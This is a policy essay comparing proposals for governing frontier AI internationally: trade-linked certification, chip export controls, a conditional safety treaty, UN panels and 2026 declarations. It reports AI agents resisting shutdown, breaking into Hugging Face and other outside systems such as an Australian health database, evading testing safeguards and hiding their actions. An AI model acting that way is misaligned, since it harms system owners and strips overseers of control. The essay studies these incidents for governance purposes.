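Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is fair evidence that listing countries changes their laws, but they add that it is hard to measure whether it reduces money laundering. They also report that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, despite a many-thousandfold rise in passengers. This record is more impressive but harder to interpret, because aircraft also improved enormously over those 75 years, so ICAO was responsible for only part of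 the improvement. The best support for trade penalties in general comes from a 2022 study, cited by Trager and colleagues, in which Steven Hoffman and co-authors found that treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their aims.

AI can be harder to restrict than aviation, because an airport can refuse a plane but anyone can download an open-weight model without going through customs. The major powers also have similar interests in aviation safety, and Trager and colleagues admit that these countries' interests diverge more on AI.

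### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) follows the nuclear model more closely. An International AI Agency would monitor companies and data centres directly, and might eventually inspect them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT's rule on nuclear exports, member countries would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries the agency found compliant. A country that later complied could start buying again.

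Belfield focuses on chips because they are few and easy to trace. He and his co-authors estimated in an earlier paper that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips, so the agreement could leave out ordinary electronics. A basic registry would need reports from only six companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. Inspectors could later audit the registry at random. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that spot checks would probably reveal a large diversion.

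The agreement would need few founding members, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain. Belfield thinks these countries would take part to avoid being undercut by a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven. He expects some importers, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to resent the rules.

### The conditional AI safety treaty

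A shortage of chips holds back outsiders but does not stop a company inside the scheme from building AI it cannot control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals and recommends a conditional AI safety treaty, which deals with that danger more directly. The treaty would let development continue only if auditors found the risks acceptable.

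The treaty's obligations begin when a developer's training compute passes a threshold. Scholefield and colleagues leave the figure to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. Most of the proposals they reviewed put the threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Ideally the treaty would apply to military as well as civilian AI. It would make no exception for an international laboratory, which some other plans would allow to build AI that companies may not.

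Public bodies, usually the safety institutes, would audit the models. They would examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers, at intervals during development, when there is still time to stop. Accredited private firms could check whether the developer protects its weights from theft and manages risk properly. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one used. An institute might also ask for a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer shows that risks stay below a set level. Scholefield and colleagues point to American nuclear regulation, which aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year.

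If an institute judged a model's risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make sure that development paused. Scholefield and colleagues describe the network of institutes as having authority to order a pause, but their detailed provisions leave enforcement to governments. The provisions do not specify what a developer must do to resume, or what other countries may do if a government ignores a failed audit. They also include no trade penalty, even though Scholefield and colleagues rate trade and the sharing of AI's benefits as the most promising incentives. Combining their audits with the IAIO's import bans would supply that penalty.

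A harder problem is deciding what counts as a pass. The treaty requires the institutes to be convinced that a model is acceptably safe, yet Britain's own institute said in 2024 that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that failing these tests is more informative than doing well on them. A model that fails a test of biology knowledge probably can't help anyone make a weapon, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. As models improve, fewer will fail such tests. Strict auditors might then have to stop nearly all frontier development, making the treaty close to a ban, while lenient ones would approve models they could not show to be safe.

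### Agencies with a wider remit

Other proposals attach similar powers to a broader organisation. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four possible institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would seek scientific agreement on risks and benefits.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.
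- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop AI or buy access to it for countries that companies serve poorly.
- An AI Safety Project would give researchers the computers and models they need to study safety.

The governance organisation resembles the IAIO, and the two papers share several co-authors. Countries might join it to get chips, avoid import restrictions or use the Collaborative's technology. The IAIO plan leaves that last reward largely to others. Offering it is risky, because sharing powerful general-purpose models could spread the abilities that the standards are meant to contain.

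Ho and colleagues acknowledge that international bodies write standards slowly, while a model that was at the frontier a year ago may already be outdated and widely available. They think a club of friendly countries could move faster but might find it harder to recruit others afterwards. Trager and colleagues are more optimistic about starting with a small group and expanding. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, doubts that either route leads to a worldwide agency, because China, Russia and the United States agree that nuclear proliferation is harmful but have no comparable agreement about AI.

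Kirchschlaeger (2024), in *Securing a peaceful, sustainable, and humane future*, calls for a UN agency with power over market approval. He names it the International Data-Based Systems Agency because he finds the term "artificial intelligence" misleading. It would supervise AI worldwide, support national regulators and base its decisions on human rights, so it would cover issues from privacy and disinformation to military uses. T20 Brasil published a policy brief urging the G20 group of large economies to support the agency.

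Kirchschlaeger prefers the IAEA to ICAO as a model because he thinks it is an institution "with teeth". But the IAEA does not decide which reactors may be sold, and its penalties are mild. He proposes creating the new agency through a UN resolution that adopts its statute. A General Assembly resolution would not by itself oblige any government to ban the sale of unapproved products, so the agency would still need national import laws like those in the IAIO plan.

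Certifying products also serves a different purpose from certifying countries. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that companies have a commercial reason to seek certification for their systems, because it gives them easier access to foreign markets. But a buyer can't learn from one product's certificate what other developers in the same country are training.

### What happens to a country that refuses

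Arden is a hypothetical country with a strong software industry but no chip factories. Its AI companies make $2 billion in profit a year, $1.2 billion of it from exports. Of that export profit, 35% comes from the United States, 25% from China, 30% from other countries that have joined the IAIO and 10% from countries that haven't. Meeting the standards would cost Arden $600 million a year in staff, fees and delayed products. All these numbers are invented.

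Arden's government decides not to apply. At first nothing happens, because the IAIO has no penalties of its own and only leaves Arden off its list. Then the import laws of the certified countries take effect. Arden's companies lose their customers there, and a foreign carmaker that uses their design software switches to another supplier to protect its own sales. Chip shipments stop too. The chips already in Arden keep working, but its companies cannot buy the next generation or use licensed data centres abroad. After a few years their models are too weak to sell well even in the markets that remain open. The government can end this by passing the licensing laws and, if it has no competent regulator, asking the IAIO to do the monitoring.

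How much of this happens depends on whether the United States and China have joined by the time the import laws take effect. The table assumes that the other main chipmaking countries, including Taiwan, have joined, so the United States or China would have to make its own chips if it stayed out.

| Which of the two has joined | Export profit Arden loses each year | Where it can still buy advanced chips |
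|---|---|---|
| United States and China | $1.08 billion | Nowhere |
| United States only | $780 million | China, if it has any to spare |
| China only | $660 million | United States, if it has any to spare |
| Neither | $360 million | Either, if it has any to spare |

If Arden considered only lost sales, it would accept the $600 million cost of complying in the first three cases and refuse in the fourth. But it could also redirect exports to a great power outside the scheme. If that replaced a third of its lost profit, refusing would cost Arden $520 million with only the United States inside and $440 million with only China inside, both less than the cost of complying. Certification would then reliably pay only if both powers had joined, although a shortage of chips might still make it worthwhile if the power outside had few to sell.

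If the United States stayed out, the countries enforcing the rules would also badly hurt their own businesses, because they would have to shut out American AI and everything made with it. Probably few governments would keep that up for long. Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective. They expect that if the two adopted an agreement with trade conditions, other countries would have a powerful incentive to sign.

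### Countries that can afford to refuse

Suppose that a much larger country makes its own chips and that its AI companies earn $50 billion a year at home and $5 billion abroad. Losing every export market would cost them about 9% of their profits, compared with 60% for Arden's companies, and a chip embargo would also do less damage. The United States comes closest, although it relies on factories in Taiwan for most of its advanced chips and would be hurt by an embargo that Taiwan joined. China has its own leading developers and a huge home market, so its incentive to seek certification is weaker too, though how much weaker depends on the quality of its chips. Such a country could also reduce the pressure on others that had refused certification by selling to them.

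Belfield replies that advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months, so a country needs a continuing supply. He judged in September 2024 that an independent Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away, but his argument weakens as China's chips improve. He adds that his agreement would treat China better than existing US export controls do, because it offers a way to regain access to chips. Yet he thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely. Under the IAIO plan, too, China could be certified and still be refused chips, which makes the reward for joining rather doubtful.

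Trager and colleagues have a better argument for the great powers, which is that they share an interest in preventing a global catastrophe and in keeping dangerous models away from smaller groups. The IAIO could also reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, and those countries' companies would deal only with their own regulators. This might well persuade a government that already takes the danger seriously, but one that doesn't would see little reason to restrain its companies, and the threat of lost exports is too small to change its mind. Trade penalties could therefore spread an agreement between the United States and China to countries like Arden, but they are unlikely to produce that agreement.

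## The case for agreeing on the risks first and building the body later

A ban and a trade scheme both work best among governments that already fear the same danger. Supporters of a more gradual approach think most governments don't yet share that fear, and that states will not open their data centres to inspectors to guard against a danger they don't recognise. They would start with evidence that every government can accept, then develop shared tests and incident reports, and create an institution with real powers only after these had built some trust.

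UN Secretary-General Guterres described much of this programme to the Security Council on 24 November 2026. According to Xinhua, he began with the UN's scientific panel, which gives all countries the same evidence. He then asked for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify its risks. Finally, he asked for a multilateral framework and independent oversight, as he had in Barbados the day before.

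### How each step prepares the next

A country that accepts inspection risks revealing commercial or military secrets to foreign officials, and an unfavourable finding could lead to penalties. A government will take those risks only if it believes the danger from AI is real, and it has reasons to doubt what others tell it. A rival might exaggerate the danger to slow it down, and a company might do so to advertise how powerful its products are. A conclusion reached by scientists from every region is harder to dismiss on such grounds.

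Governments can believe that a danger exists without knowing what an inspector should look for. The auditors in the conditional AI safety treaty would face this problem, since nobody has agreed what counts as a safe result. If safety institutes in five countries ran the same test on one model and got the same result, their governments could base a rule on that test. If the results differed, it would be better to find out before anyone's trade or security depended on them.

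Incident reports also belong at this stage. Reporting an incident does a government little harm beyond embarrassment, and it helps others judge that government's honesty. Admitting a failure nobody else had noticed makes a government's next report more believable, and being caught hiding one makes it less so. States already use such reports to reassure each other about nuclear safety, through the IAEA, and about disease outbreaks, through the World Health Organization.

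An agency founded at the end of this process could take over definitions and tests that governments already used. Governments would benefit from the early steps even if no agency followed, since a hospital, for example, doesn't need a treaty to fix a weakness it learns about from an incident report. But because the early steps are useful on their own, governments can easily stop there, publishing test results and reporting incidents for years while refusing to admit inspectors.

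### Why the UN's advisers did not recommend an agency in 2024

The fullest official case for this approach is in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI, published on 19 September 2024. Guterres had announced the group in June 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. They considered what a new international agency might do, what form it might take and when it might start, as Guterres had asked, but did not recommend creating one.

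Their consultations had convinced them that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. They also found that governments had little appetite for what the United Nations report called "an expensive new organization". Better evidence of danger might answer the first objection, but it would not necessarily change the second, which is about money and politics.

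The advisers also doubted that the nuclear model would fit. The IAEA's bargain concerned weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide, and the advisers expected AI weapons to be neither. They were cautious about aviation and shipping as models too, because officials can easily tell civilian planes and ships from military ones but cannot make that distinction with general-purpose AI.

Much of the groundwork was also missing. A total of 118 countries had joined none of the seven most prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Those that took part were inconsistent. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, but not the ministerial statement from the next, in Seoul six months later. Experts had not agreed on definitions even of "safety" and "transparency", so an inspector in 2024 would have had no common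 standard to apply.

The advisers therefore proposed smaller steps: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, an exchange for technical standards, a network and a fund to help poorer countries, a framework for training data, and a small office in the UN Secretariat. Governments could use the dialogue to voluntarily report AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. Once governments had formalised safety standards, "an eventual agency" could use them as the basis for monitoring. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the advisers' report with helping to bring about the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

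The advisers modeled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists have given governments a common account of global warming since 1988. The advisers concluded from the IPCC's history that states need a shared scientific understanding before they will accept a common policy. The climate record supports this only in part. Governments negotiated on the basis of the IPCC's findings, but global emissions kept rising for decades afterwards.

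Although the advisers decided against a more powerful institution, they said states might need one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Possible signs included the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and indications of superintelligence, which the advisers did not see in the AI of 2024. The institution might set safety standards, monitor systems that threatened international peace, investigate incidents, verify compliance and coordinate emergency responses.

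The first of those signs has arguably appeared. By September 2026 the UN's scientists could find no assurance that humans can reliably keep AI agents under control. But the advisers didn't specify how to measure their thresholds or who would decide when the world had crossed one. Crossing a threshold also wouldn't automatically start a formal process, because the advisers left that decision to member states.

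Their main precedent also took discouragingly long to develop. Governments began to limit chemical weapons with the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and went further in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, but the convention that the OPCW verifies dates only from 1993. The advisers themselves warned that a response that waits for a threat to emerge may come too late, because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque. They proposed to watch for threats through continued scientific assessments.

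### The scientific panel and its September warning

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its members come from all five UN regions. Rudaw reports that its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as recording scientific agreement and disagreement while remaining "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The panel can report that a method of controlling AI does not work, but it cannot tell governments to ban, license or inspect anything. This restriction makes it easier for states with opposite policies to accept the same findings. It also prevents the panel from proposing the agency that its evidence might justify.

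The panel presented that report just before the Global Dialogue met in July 2026. It found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI were lacking and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

Its next publication was about the hacking of Hugging Face that July. The company counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents were involved in an incident in May, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached real systems belonging to outsiders during similar tests.

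The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its brief on the Hugging Face incident on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said researchers had long thought this could happen when an AI had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

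The panel's immediate lesson was that somebody had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Safeguards designed today might then fail once agents can understand them and plan around them, which is what the panel meant by calling the traditional model of safeguarding "unravelling". The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it added that uncertainty about the future is not evidence that AI will stay controllable.

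The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure at one company could spread across borders. This matters for the gradual approach because it gives a government with no frontier developers of its own a reason to care how other countries supervise theirs.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute the panel's reading in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the incident was mainly a failure of corporate oversight, and that the panel treated a company's misconduct as a technical mystery and neglected the tested remedy of making companies liable for harm. They also criticise the panel's choice of case and call the panel opaque. Dignum can't easily be dismissed as an opponent of UN involvement, since she sat on the advisory body that proposed such a panel.

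The two readings overlap, because the panel blamed poor cybersecurity first, but they lead to different policies. A government persuaded by Tucker and colleagues could pass a liability law by itself, while one persuaded by Bengio would want other countries to act too. The panel has given governments a common set of facts about Hugging Face, but they may still disagree about how to respond.

Researchers have been working toward a narrower agreement on which problems in AI safety research are most urgent. They updated their list at a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, and Singapore AISI published it as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Like the panel's findings, the list does not commit any government to act.

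### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On the day the panel issued its warning, a group of political leaders went further in a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They also wanted to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

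In the first of its three points, the Call asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. In the second, it asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.

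The third point asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". The institution would be able to set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds (agreed levels of dangerous ability).

This is a cautious description of an agency. The IAEA sends its own inspectors, but a body that only "enables" verification might approve test methods or train evaluators and leave the checking to national institutes. The consequence of crossing a threshold is also mild, since the Call would have states hold a meeting. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a developer that reached the upper limit would have to stop, and under OpenAI's 2023 proposal it would answer to an authority that could restrict deployment.

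Even a meeting under the Call's third point would require companies and governments to act on the first two. Suppose governments set the threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended company without human help. Somebody would have to design a test for that ability, developers would have to let evaluators run it, and the evaluators would have to tell other countries the result. The Call asks for all of these things in its first two points, separately from the third.

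At publication, the Call had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Among the others were the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The Call remained open for others to endorse. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, did not sign, and neither Britain nor France was on the original list.

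The Call is not legally binding. Its "mandatory" testing would be required only if a government passed a law, and the leaders did not promise to pass one. They also did not set a date for exploring the institution or say who should explore it. The Call is valuable mainly because it records that a fairly varied group of governments now endorses the idea of an institution with some role in verification. Two years earlier, the UN's advisers had found little interest in such an institution.

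Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls but thought the situation too urgent for coordination alone. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, urged every country to license AI companies immediately, make them and their executives liable for harm, and exclude those that cannot meet basic safety requirements. He also wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. This is a good objection to finishing each step of the gradual sequence before starting the next, because a country could do most of these things under its own law while it waited for others to agree on the evidence.

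### What speakers asked of the Security Council

Two days later, on 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France called the meeting and argued that AI makes it easier to get expertise that could help someone carry out cyber, biological or chemical attacks, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The forum mattered because the Council can bind every UN member unless a permanent member uses its veto.

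Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. He wanted democratic processes and accountable governments to shape those decisions, and said this would require international cooperation. He pointed out that rival countries had cooperated before over powerful new technologies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

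According to Aguirre's summary of their briefings, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These requests fit the middle of the gradual sequence and are much milder than the authority Altman proposed in 2023.

Bengio went further and called for licensing of frontier AI. He told the Council that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He said independent experts had validated the evidence of how the agents behaved, though he acknowledged a common suspicion that the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." The panel he co-chairs could not have recommended licensing, because its mandate does not cover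 policy.

Britain, a permanent member of the Council, made its own request at that year's General Assembly. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for coordinated international action on the most critical risks of frontier AI, according to the government's written answer to a member of parliament (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). His argument was partly economic, since the government expected that dealing with these risks would help adoption and growth.

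The Council meeting was a briefing, and none of these requests obliges a government or company to act. In their responses, the United States and China took opposite positions on whether the world needs global rules. Even so, interest in AI had grown. Speakers raised it in 128 of the 194 statements in that year's General Debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

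The center, part of New York University, saw separate efforts at cooperation that might eventually merge at the UN. Like-minded countries were forming coalitions, the United States and China had a narrow deal on AI incidents, and the UN was developing processes open to everyone. The steps in the gradual plan are therefore happening partly at the same time and among different groups of countries. This could be faster than taking the steps in order, but it could also leave each group with its own tests and definitions.

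### The Paris Declaration

The next attempt brought governments and companies into the same agreement. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies met in Paris to sign the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Five of them had signed the Call for Control at publication. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

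The signatories agreed to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering misuse as well as loss of control, with shared technical standards and tools. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This could help evaluators in different countries compare their results. They often cannot do so now, which holds up every other plan.

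In the second area, responsibility, developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Their promise on independent evaluation is weaker. They would support qualified outside evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A company that gives outsiders little access now could argue that it already complies. National authorities set or recognise the safety standards in this part of the declaration, so no international body gains power over the companies.

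The third area covers incident reports and early warnings. Governments agreed to offer secure channels for whistleblowers. The Paris signatories also recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This is weaker than the Call for Control, whose signatories wanted to explore creating an institution.

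The declaration creates no new body and contains no deadlines or penalties. The Dutch government classes it as a diplomatic statement. It still places more demands on companies than the Call does, because these companies signed it themselves and made some promises that outsiders can check. For example, if OpenAI or Anthropic released a model without disclosing its known risks, critics could cite the declaration but not enforce it.

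A case from Australia suggests how much the missing details matter. On the day of the Security Council meeting, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. If this happened again, the Paris Declaration would help Australian officials somewhat, because OpenAI has committed to sharing information about incidents. But the text does not specify how soon a company must report, which government it must tell or what it must hand over, and neither Australia nor the United States signed it. Australia did sign the Call, which asks governments to share incident reports but provides no channel for them. Australian officials would have to rely on OpenAI's goodwill or on whatever national law applied.

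### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to get a broader agreement through the G20, whose members include the United States and China. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the UK would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He feared that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The government also suspected that attackers had used AI tools in a recent cyberattack on its work and pensions department.

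The Prime Minister's Office set out four "guardrails" for the compact in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

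The third guardrail comes closest to verification, but the government has not said who would choose the experts, what access they would have or what would happen after a bad result. None of the guardrails requires a new international body. A later agency could enforce rules based on them, but so could national regulators working separately.

The plan relies heavily on Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute was due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham offered its expertise to other countries, which would help those that cannot afford their own institute. More countries could then read test results for themselves, as the gradual approach requires.

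In a letter that Burnham asked it to publish, the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The warning strengthens the case for agreeing on the danger, but it also gives less reason to expect that agreed standards would contain it.

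As of early December 2026, the compact is a British aim with no agreed text, so it binds nobody. The government has said it will set out its full G20 priorities only after the Miami summit. Even a finished compact would probably be a political promise, because the G20 cannot make binding law and has no inspectors. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), an article for the think tank Chatham House, concludes that Britain can lead on this but needs the support of the United States and China.

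Britain wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 talks stall, Britain could be left without either the compact or the law.

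## The case for leaving control with states

Any worldwide agreement on frontier AI needs the United States to take part, and the US government rejects the idea of an international authority over AI. People who share this view want each government to control the AI companies on its own territory, where courts and voters can hold officials to account. For dangers that cross borders, they would rely on narrow deals between the countries concerned. They also think an international authority could make everyone less safe.

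### What could go wrong with a world body

One objection to an international body is that it would be slow. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, said after a Security Council debate in 2025 that AI evolves "faster than diplomatic consensus can form". A national government can act within days. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. By contrast, China's premier proposed WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organisation, in July 2025, and the Chinese government was still setting it up in November 2026. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has asked WAICO to inspect anything. The objection also counts more against founding an agency during an emergency than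 against having one ready beforehand.

Governments also worry that rivals would capture the organisation. Its members would choose the staff, write the standards and vote on complaints, so a majority could use safety rules to hold back the leading country. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, partly because it expected the West to dominate the new authority. Capture can also be gradual. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, argues that an institution such as WAICO can shape what counts as good practice by training officials and setting technical standards, without replacing older bodies.

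A veto would protect each great power from a hostile majority, but it would also let that power block inspections of itself, as in MIRI's draft treaty.

A treaty may also restrain honest governments more than dishonest ones. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons but secretly ran a huge programme to make them. If one country stopped frontier development as promised and another continued in secret, the second would take the lead. The seriousness of this problem depends on how well inspectors can detect cheating. The objection also applies to national rules, because a country that regulates its own companies strictly gives countries that don't an advantage. The Trump administration accepts this and opposes strict regulation at home as well.

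An organisation that could halt AI development anywhere would also be a danger itself, because it would hold enormous power and no electorate could vote it out. Even some supporters of a worldwide halt take this seriously. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher, who both work at MIRI and favour an international halt, compare it with three approaches that leave control with states. They rate each approach on four dangers, including "bad lock-in", in which harmful values or an authoritarian regime become permanent.

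| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US government project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| States threaten to sabotage each other | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and someone less worried about loss of control would fill in the table differently. But lock-in is the one danger on which they don't give their preferred plan the best rating, judging it no safer than light regulation. They rate the American project worse because it would give one government control of AI. Someone who fears concentrated power therefore has reason to keep several independent governments involved, and at least as much reason to oppose national dominance as to oppose a world agency.

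### The American position in 2026

The United States had already made its refusal clear in September 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his country "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The US view was that the UN was the wrong place to manage AI and that countries should keep control of their own policies. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, took the speech to mean that the UN would not dictate American policy and that the United States intended to lead in AI permanently.

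Kratsios repeated the refusal at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said AI could not bring a brighter future "if it is subject to bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In the published text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he begins by recalling how Vice President J.D. Vance had tried to move the debate "from safety to opportunity" in Paris a year earlier.

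The administration offers other countries what it calls "real AI sovereignty" in place of global governance. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) pairs this offer with supplying American technology to allies. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, expanded on the idea in June at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led technology partnership. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he urged governments not to try to build every layer of the AI supply chain at home, but to seek "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, through partnerships among free-market economies. A country that followed this advice would be free of UN rules but might depend heavily on American suppliers.

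President Trump took the same line at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, saying that the United States would encourage AI and reject any global mechanism to control it, according to Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*. The next day, Kratsios addressed the Security Council meeting at which Bengio called for licensing. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation recorded. His warning was a little softer than the 2025 speech, since it left room for governments to discuss AI, even at the UN, so long as the talks did not produce an authority.

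A few hours before meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington on 24 September, Trump posted that "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for all AI, would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Trump took a more cooperative position in China's account of the meeting, agreeing that the two countries should keep up their dialogue on AI and work together more. Stan notes that the White House had not published its own account by the following morning.

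In September Trump had called fears of AI a hoax, but by November he was more willing to accept some controls. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The change affects what the government might do at home, but it has not brought the United States closer to supporting an international agency.

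In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted Trump's September post with the position of even China's leader. Isolation matters less to the United States than it would to most countries, because other governments cannot effectively regulate the leading American companies without US help.

### The White House Accord and control at home

The administration's substitute for international rules is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with Trump on 29 September 2026 and described in *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the American law firm Arnold & Porter. In December the White House added deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum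 standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

The Accord has some of the advantages that opponents of a world body promise. The government and a handful of companies got from signatures to deadlines in about two months, and the United States did not have to wait for China or anyone else. Outside auditors may also see more than the evaluators in the Paris Declaration, who were promised access only where "appropriate". But the companies will have to hire their auditors before the minimum standards are due, and a company could withdraw from a voluntary commitment if it became expensive.

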